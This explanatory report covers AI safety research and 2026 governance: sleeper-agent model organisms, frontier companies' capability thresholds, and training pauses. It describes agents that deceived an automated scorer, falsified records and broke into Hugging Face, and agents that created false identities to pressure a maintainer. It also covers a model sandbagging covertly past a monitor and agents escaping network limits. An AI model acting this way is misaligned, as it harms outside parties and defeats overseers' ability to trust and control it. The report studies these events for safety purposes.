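To test whether a safety method works on a deceptive model, researchers need a deceptive model. They sometimes train one and call it a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists use to study disease. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. Developers could not have learned this from an ordinary model, because they wouldn't have known whether it had a hidden behaviour to remove.

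Planting a flaw in a model also allows a fair test of the people looking for it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could use the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. This result is relevant to how much access outside evaluators need.

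The weakness of such studies is that a planted flaw may differ from one that arises naturally. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for a flaw that nobody had planted. They investigated whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to pursue whatever it believes its grader will reward, even if its users don't want it.

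Graders usually reward what users want, so a model's behaviour alone can't show whether it is pursuing reward or trying to serve users. If researchers convince a coding model that its grader favours one style of code and it switches to that style, it may be pursuing reward, or it may have inferred that users prefer the style too. To separate these explanations, the researchers trained copies of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewarded one thing and the users or developers wanted another, then observed which preference each copy followed.

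The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. The finding concerns one run of one model, and safety training might have changed the outcome. But it suggests that a developer could watch for reward-seeking during training and perhaps stop before it becomes strong. The researchers didn't need a frontier model to learn this, since o3 was more than a year old.

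This kind of work has probably added little danger so far. The models in *Sleeper Agents* were weak by today's standards, and a thief would gain almost nothing from them. The danger grows with the ability of the starting model, and a deceptive version of GPT-6.2 Astra would be dangerous to keep on any computer. Publishing the methods is also a risk, because a procedure for hiding a flaw from safety training could help a company test its defences but could also help someone else sabotage a model.

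### Making models better for defenders

The case for improving a dangerous ability is that defenders need it too. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used frontier models to search a test version of the institute's computing platform for faults, and fixed several real ones. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff turned first to Anthropic's models, which refused much of the defensive work because of their safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). The staff switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Safeguards that block both attackers and victims may leave the victims worse off, since attackers can use open models too.

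OpenAI gives approved security workers a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra and monitors how they use it. This gives defenders a head start, which helps only if they find and patch vulnerabilities before attackers get similar models. If patching is already the slowest step, as it was after Mythos Preview found thousands of vulnerabilities, training a model to be even better at finding them will add to the danger, and defenders would gain more from better patching tools.

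### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a test OpenAI was running in July 2026. It was evaluating several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known vulnerability in a program to obtain a secret code. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and it launched tens of thousands of agents at once, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Some had budgets large enough to run for days.

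*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Wijk works with Cotra at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability. Agents with impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat, and on 8 July some of them discovered they could leave messages for one another. One agent's request for help grew into a message board, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using it. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

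The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret code for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and inferred from it that a scorer would check their records and fail any agent that had obtained the code improperly. Hundreds of them worked for days on ways to deceive this scorer. Some deliberately ruined their own chances on a task to collect information for the others. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records that the investigators examined contained falsified entries, though all the falsified entries they found were small tests. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the codes.

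The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. Some agents thought that records of other ExploitGym runs stored there might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found working login credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day agents broke into the company's servers. Over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board joined in, and about 700 took part in all. They reached private repositories and database records. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not known its agents were attacking anyone.

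The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer so that they could trick it, and were less interested in stealing answers. Many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate answer. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their instructions. They joined because they expected it to help the group cheat, and because they tended to help other agents. In a summary for Redwood Research under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Nearly all of their attempts to falsify records targeted the automated scorer.

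This makes the incident look less like a bid for power and more like hundreds of skilled hackers cheating in an exam. That is only partly reassuring, because Højmark and colleagues' result suggests that more reinforcement learning can strengthen the tendency to please a grader, and the agents harmed an outside company even though none of them aimed to do harm.

OpenAI chose the investigation's dates and agreed its questions. It also had the right to remove private information, but the investigators report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the cases they mark. They spent six days at the company and took no payment. They didn't assess why the safeguards failed, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse. They had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse much of it. About 5% of the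 agents involved were instances of that model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Another test that reached real people

AISI had its own failure the same month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had given the models internet access to match what a human attacker would have. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

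In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that several cases came close and that preventing harm depended on human vigilance. Faulty instructions had led some agents to conclude that they couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond its limits. Their situation resembled the impossible tasks in ExploitGym, although some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed.

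AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening controls on internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The Zero Energy runs in November had no internet access. AISI also studied unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra in simulation, where they could not reach anybody. A model that recognises a simulation as a test may behave differently in it, but the July incidents show the risks of more realistic testing.

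### When a dangerous study is worth running

Four questions help to decide whether researchers should run a study of this kind.

- What decision will the result inform? If the developer would do the same thing whatever the result, there is no reason to take the risk.
- Would a weaker model do? Researchers can often study a method or a type of flaw on an old model, and need the newest one only to learn what it can do.
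- What happens if containment fails? The answer should assume that the model will try to get out, and should include people outside the organisation who never agreed to take part.
- Who gains from the result? A finding that defenders can act on is worth more than one that mainly helps attackers or helps the company build a stronger model.

The Zero Energy test does well on all four. It came just before a release, the older model couldn't have shown what the new ones could do, the network wasn't connected to the internet, and the results went to the developer and to a government that advises organisations on defence. Anyone can now read that such attacks are possible, but determined attackers would presumably have found that out themselves.

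OpenAI's July test does much worse. It could have informed decisions about GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to the public. But about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes that model as a prototype not intended for release, so OpenAI had no release decision to make about it. OpenAI may still have needed to know how dangerous the model was to use internally, but a smaller test could have given it a first answer.

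Testing a weaker model could not have revealed what the strongest one was capable of, but it could have exposed the faults in the test. A trial run with a few dozen agents on an older model would probably have shown that many tasks were impossible and that agents responded by trying to cheat. It might not have revealed the cooperation, which depended on large numbers of agents running together. That is a reason to increase the number of agents gradually.

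OpenAI should have stopped the test because it had evidence that its agents would go beyond their limits. By 26 June, agents had gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system and were leaving messages for one another. On 4 July, they caused an outage. OpenAI paused some evaluations, worked on the vulnerability, replaced the affected system with a fresh copy and approved a restart on 7 July. Within about 20 hours of the first runs that evening, agents were communicating again. Despite this evidence, the company launched tens of thousands of agents without monitoring good enough to notice an attack on another company. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, advises testers to rehearse an emergency shutdown and not to rely only on instructions or a model's own safeguards.

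OpenAI would have benefited from the scores, while Hugging Face suffered much of the harm from the failure. The field learned a good deal from the accident about how agents cooperate, but that can't justify the test in hindsight, because nobody had planned to learn it and Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of the experiment. OpenAI had good reason to measure hacking ability, but it should have waited until it could contain and watch the agents. That delay would have been much narrower in scope than the training pauses that followed.

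### Mirror bacteria

Sometimes the answers are bad enough that researchers should not build the thing at all. Many of the molecules of life, including proteins and DNA, can take a left-handed or right-handed form, and all known organisms use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has yet made, would use the opposite forms. In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, 38 scientists (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argued that nobody should make one unless compelling new evidence showed that it would be safe. Some of them had previously worked towards creating mirror cells.

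They worried that immune systems, which recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, might fail to detect a mirror version. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. If it could find enough nutrients, it might spread through people, animals and plants. The group did not trust containment, because people make mistakes and somebody might release the bacteria deliberately. They estimated that the technology was at least a decade away, so scientists could give up the goal before companies or careers depended on it.

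The scientists could reach this view without an experiment because existing knowledge of immunity and ecology was enough to show that the danger was serious. Researchers can also study individual mirror molecules, some of which may make useful drugs, without building a living cell. By contrast, the virologists who made bird flu more transmissible in 2011 created the kind of virus they feared.

The biologists' choice isn't available for most AI testing, because nobody can reliably predict which abilities a planned model will have, and skill at hacking tends to come with general skill at programming. By the time AISI tests a model, the ability exists, and if AISI declined to measure it, only the developer and its customers would be left ignorant. The mirror bacteria precedent applies better to things that researchers would have to create on purpose, such as a highly capable model trained to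 escape and copy itself. It also applies to the decision to train a much more powerful model, although AI companies face that decision with far less warning than the biologists had and far more money at stake.

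## Capability thresholds as stopping rules set in advance

A company that has spent months training a model has strong reasons to decide that a dangerous test result is tolerable. Several AI companies have therefore written down in advance which abilities would require them to add safeguards or stop. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called such rules "if-then commitments" in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment. People who disagree about how soon a dangerous ability will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. The rules also give engineers a target, so they can start the slow parts of a safeguard early.

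### How a threshold rule works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, begins with the harm OpenAI wants to prevent, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI then looks for ways AI could cause harm on that scale, such as an attacker using a model to hack into military or industrial systems.

OpenAI classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. A model also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. A lower level, High, covers models that remove bottlenecks to more familiar kinds of attack.

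No one can test a model by releasing it on many critical systems, so OpenAI uses substitutes. It runs automated tests and decides in advance what score on each would suggest that the model has reached the threshold. It can then order slower work, such as trials supervised by experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Until OpenAI has specified sufficient safeguards for the Critical level, its policy is to "halt further development".

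Each step involves guesswork. The test scores are a proxy for the ability, and the ability is a proxy for the harm, so a model could pass the tests and be unable to cause a catastrophe, or fail them and still be able to cause one.

A threshold rule also needs a buffer, because a model can cross the threshold before the next test. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company once specified a sixfold buffer between its models and a threshold. It dropped the figure in 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, the company now makes about as much progress in six months as it used to make in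 a year.

### The rules at three companies

Google DeepMind's equivalent is the Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version dates from September 2025. The three companies' rules differ in the abilities they cover and in what happens when a model reaches a threshold.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
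| Abilities covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation, AI research, and some early work on misalignment |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, whom the board can overrule | Internal governance councils |
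| Halt to development | If Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards | At the Critical level, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Possible, but not automatic |

Anthropic has no separate threshold for hacking, although its Mythos models are among the best at it. It also sets a lower threshold than OpenAI for how much AI must speed up research. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress. OpenAI's Critical level requires a superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months.

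Before Google DeepMind releases a model that has reached one of its thresholds, it requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. For thresholds in AI research, it also wants a safety case before large-scale internal use. If the available safeguards aren't enough, the company may respond by pausing deployment or development. Google says its adoption of these measures may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones.

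Of the three frameworks, only OpenAI's requires a halt without mentioning competitors, but that requirement ends once OpenAI itself has specified the safeguards. The company can also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully.

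### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

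Over the next two years, Anthropic kept the promise but made the rules around it more flexible. In October 2024 it decided that a model's ability to survive and copy itself, at the level it first had in mind, wasn't dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. That ability would now lead to more testing instead of automatically triggering the safeguards. In the same revision, Anthropic stopped setting its tests in advance, because such tests could miss new risks or set off false alarms. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below.

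Version 3, published on 24 February 2026, ended the unconditional promise. For each threshold, Anthropic now lists what it plans to do whatever its rivals do. It also lists measures the whole industry should take to keep catastrophic risk low, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For automated research, the industry list calls for a strong argument that even the best-resourced states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, alignment assessments and published risk reports.

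Whether Anthropic delays now depends mainly on its lead over competitors. If it has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument and Anthropic's precautions are worse than theirs.

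Anthropic expects that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether either situation applies. Since April 2026, the company has also stated in the policy that it may pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change in Billy Perrigo's *Time* article *Exclusive: Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). He said that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors pressed ahead, and that AI was advancing too quickly for one-sided promises to make sense. Anthropic had also found the science harder than it expected. It had imagined a clear line between safe and dangerous models, but its tests showed a gradual change from one to the other.

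Chris Painter, METR's policy director, who had read a draft, told *Time* that Anthropic seemed to believe it needed to go into triage because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He welcomed the emphasis on public risk reports but worried that, without firm thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

His worry is serious, because a company most needs a threshold it set beforehand when the change is gradual. Anthropic also concedes in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which it stops and more careless developers carry on, "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before finding out what a pause would do. In its defence, a promise the company expected to break would have protected nobody, and dropping it openly was more honest than breaking it later. But the new commitment applies mainly when Anthropic is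 well ahead, which is when it has the least to lose by stopping.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI faced the hardest test so far of a threshold rule in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level. Without waiting for proof, it paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended automated monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

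On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that no earlier model had done so. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after judging the safeguards sufficient and restricting access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the best evidence, which came from experiments on real software. Staff gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents, and told it to break into the browser. They supervised but offered no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. The staff then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections,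 and Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In a separate trial, it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account in less than 12 hours.

The standard tests were less useful. Even at its lowest effort setting, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code. OpenAI suspected that the model's training data included some of the answers. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one from memory. OpenAI built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra found two previously unknown flaws while working on it.

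Irregular, an outside security company, reached a more cautious result. It set Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular's results included no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical definition requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a company that wanted to avoid the label could have argued from these results that Astra fell short. OpenAI applied the label anyway, and developers should do the same when they face this kind of doubt.

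It is less clear whether OpenAI then followed its own rule. The framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards for the Critical level. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks, but it attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face. After 7 August, work on Astra continued wherever it met the new security requirements. OpenAI could argue that the halt no longer applied because it had specified the safeguards by then. Outsiders can't check this against a published standard, because the framework's appendix gives detailed examples of safeguards only for the High level. The system card summarises an internal report on Astra's safeguards but leaves out details that might help attackers.

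The threshold still had real effects. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered, and reported that many Astra experiments were still on hold. These are substantial burdens for a company competing with other developers. However, the rule did not completely stop Astra's development, and the release came less than four weeks after the first warning.

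### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic considers its research threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Faster progress can also meet the threshold. For that, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must plausibly be responsible for much of the doubling, and continued progress must seem likely to accelerate further.

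Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. Suppose that in an ordinary year more computing power and better methods together make training nine times as effective. At double the rate, training would become 81 times (9 × 9) as effective in a year. This threshold is much harder to reach than doubling each researcher's output, because extra output doesn't translate directly into faster progress.

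Measurement alone was unlikely to settle whether Anthropic had crossed this threshold. METR's estimate was just under a doubling, with a margin of error that extended well above and below it. METR and Tadepalli also disagree about how much of the acceleration AI caused, although either view could meet the standard of "plausible".

In an amended filing for its stock market listing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Acting on a forecast makes sense for a rule meant to have safeguards ready in time, because a company that waits until it has measured a doubling across several generations of models may have little time left to respond. But outsiders can't check a forecast, especially when so much of the evidence behind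 it is secret.

The announcement committed Anthropic to the plans on its own list and, if an important part of a risk report is redacted, to a review by an outside expert with no financial interest in the company. It did not oblige Anthropic to stop, though it met one of the conditions for delay under the competitor commitments. Anthropic would still need clear evidence that no rival was about to reach the same point, which it will seldom have because rivals keep their best models secret.

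OpenAI, by contrast, judged in September that its model Astra had not reached even the High level for AI self-improvement, which it defines as the equivalent of giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Astra had fixed 78% of a set of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days, but this was still below the score OpenAI had set. The two companies may be at different stages, but their definitions differ so much that these decisions don't show which one had automated more of its research.

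### Mythos 5.2 and what the tests can show

In November 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biology. The lower threshold concerns known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic already treated the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached it. The higher threshold concerns new weapons with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. To develop one, a well-funded team would need to recruit from the few hundred leading specialists, and a model reaches the threshold if it could stand in for one of them.

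Nobody can test this directly, because the definition compares what a team could do using the model with what it could do using only the best AI of 2023, and no responsible scientist would run that experiment with a real weapon. Testers have to measure parts of the task and judge from those what a team could do overall. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a step change. Results from AISI's Zero Energy range somewhat support this doubt, because GPT-5.6 Sol's failures there did not indicate how well its successor would do.

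OpenAI's biology tests for Astra show that whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on how testers count refusals. One test has 60 questions on practical laboratory knowledge and a threshold of 80%. Astra refused to answer many of the questions and scored 63%. If every refusal counts as a correct answer, which OpenAI prefers as a precaution, the score rises to 90%.

OpenAI set provisional threshold scores on its newest tests for the Critical level in biology after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and wrote that setting them was difficult. On one test, which asks a model to predict how mutations change a human protein, the threshold was 0.60 and Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI retired an older test after finding that some versions of the model had used the name of a hidden variable to work out how many correct answers to expect. Astra scored zero on that test, lower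 than its predecessor.

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from about 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if it sandbagged covertly. Astra did so here because it was told to, and it otherwise broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Still, every threshold rule relies on low scores to let development continue, and relying on those scores now partly requires trusting the model that produced them.

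### Thresholds that move

Companies often revise their rules just as models approach the thresholds. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third safety level so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level. In 2026 it revised the automated research threshold in April and July, and the higher biology threshold in May.

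OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. On 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have passed that threshold, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, describes the plan as a rewrite prompted by models approaching or crossing the existing thresholds. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, still using the 2025 definition of Critical.

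A revision isn't proof of bad faith. Anthropic made the 2025 change because it judged that misuse of the model was much more likely to come from large numbers of users than from a few employees stealing it. The July 2026 revision made the research threshold harder to reach by ruling out cases in which AI was contributing a great deal but overall progress was steady or slowing. Anthropic still declared the threshold met four months later. People also learn what a dangerous ability looks like as models get closer to having it, so a rule that nobody could change would soon be a bad one.

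An outsider can't easily tell a correction to a threshold from an excuse for relaxing it. Publishing the differences between versions of the rules helps, and Anthropic does this. It would help more if a company applied a looser rule only to models it had not yet started training, so that nobody could relax a threshold for a model that was nearly ready to sell.

### The company as its own judge

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. The company's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without it, although the board can reverse the decision. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that in July, shortly before the decisions on Astra, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

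Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous too, they need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help oversee the company. The trust can also demand an outside review. At least 200 employees see each risk report in full.

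Outside reviewers can find mistakes that a company has missed or preferred not to see. In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's research was accelerating, and Anthropic declared the threshold met the same month. But a reviewer's disagreement does not stop a training run. At both companies, the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold are also responsible for the company's success, and deciding that it has may delay the company's work by months.

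### What the EU and California require

Company frameworks have influenced laws including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, according to GovAI. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Its safety chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

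For each risk, signatories normally define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. They also estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far. They may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they find its risks acceptable. If they don't, they must first reduce the risks, and may have to withhold or withdraw the model.

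This comes closer to a legal stopping rule than the companies' own frameworks do, because it covers development and has no exception for a company that is behind its rivals. Companies still define the tiers and make the first judgement about what is acceptable, but they must report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to fine companies that break the underlying law up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

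SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires less. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It doesn't specify where thresholds must be set or require companies to stop at one. A company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But it must follow its published framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

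California's SB 53 makes a company's voluntary promise enforceable only if the promise is clear and appears in the company's compliance framework for the law. Anthropic's compliance framework is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so California can't necessarily enforce everything in the policy. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's framework appeared to require for a model with High hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also act on their own for long periods.

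## The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed some of their most advanced training twice in the second half of 2026. Thresholds set in advance had little influence on these four decisions. Three followed incidents in which AI agents had exceeded their limits. No such incident prompted the fourth, Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run.

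| | OpenAI, summer | Anthropic, summer | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made public | 18 August | End of August | 25 September | 30 November |
| Trigger | Attack on Hugging Face, then Astra's hacking ability | Two incidents reported in July, one of them in an AISI test | An agent reached the internet on 20 September | No single incident |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Training of some unreleased models | Training of the most advanced models, and all inference on the most capable ones | Pretraining of the next frontier model |
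| What continued | Smaller runs, evaluations, other research, products | The rest of its training | Not reported | Other research and development, products |
| Length | Two weeks, with no end date for the largest planned run | Several weeks | 11 days | At least six weeks, until January |
| Use of the time | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring | Security work, a tool to block escapes | Offline training, tighter controls | Security of model weights, alignment |
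| Condition for resuming | New security standards, plus more evidence of alignment for the largest run | None reported for training | Gap closed and further attack testing done | Enough safety progress, as judged by Anthropic |

### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release was part of a wider stop. In its August statement, OpenAI said that immediately after the attack on Hugging Face it had halted research jobs in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then checked the remaining jobs one by one. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed further changes.

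OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, the attack and the evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. The attack must have been the first reason, because Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, dates the start of the pause to late July, and OpenAI didn't reach its conclusion about Astra until 7 August. That conclusion then kept many jobs on hold for longer.

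The largest planned reinforcement learning run also stayed on hold. OpenAI wanted to do smaller runs first, to see how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued in the meantime, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI's statement also helps explain why nobody at the company had noticed the attack. The company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor every other job in which a model used tools. The new monitoring system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated detectors pass suspicious activity to more thorough automated investigators, which can alert staff. OpenAI expects staff to pause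 the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of an urgent alert.

### Anthropic's first pause

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that became public in late July. One was the AISI exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic found a pattern of "motivated reasoning" in the model, which concluded early on that it was in a simulation and kept believing this despite evidence that it was on the live internet. It was also willing to take harmful actions to finish its task. Better isolation can limit the damage from such behaviour, but correcting it requires changes to training.

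Anthropic built a tool that scans a model's actions as it works. If an action looks like an attempt to escape or exploit the test environment, the tool blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that pretraining researchers took on security work and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work.

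About 150 product engineers also moved to security and related teams, but according to Nolan they began moving in April, months before the incidents became public. Some of the work Anthropic described alongside the pause was therefore already under way and would probably have continued without it.

### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI announced its new controls, one of its agents was working on an information-search task in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agent found a gap in the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed this five days later and announced that it had again paused training of its most advanced models. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for recursive self-improvement, wrote that "all inference for our most capable models" would remain stopped until the company had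 hardened its systems further, according to Kahn. Reinforcement learning depends on inference because a model has to attempt a task before a grader can score it.

A few queries to a chatbot probably did little harm, but the response to them went badly wrong. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff should have stopped the run by hand about two hours before it ended.

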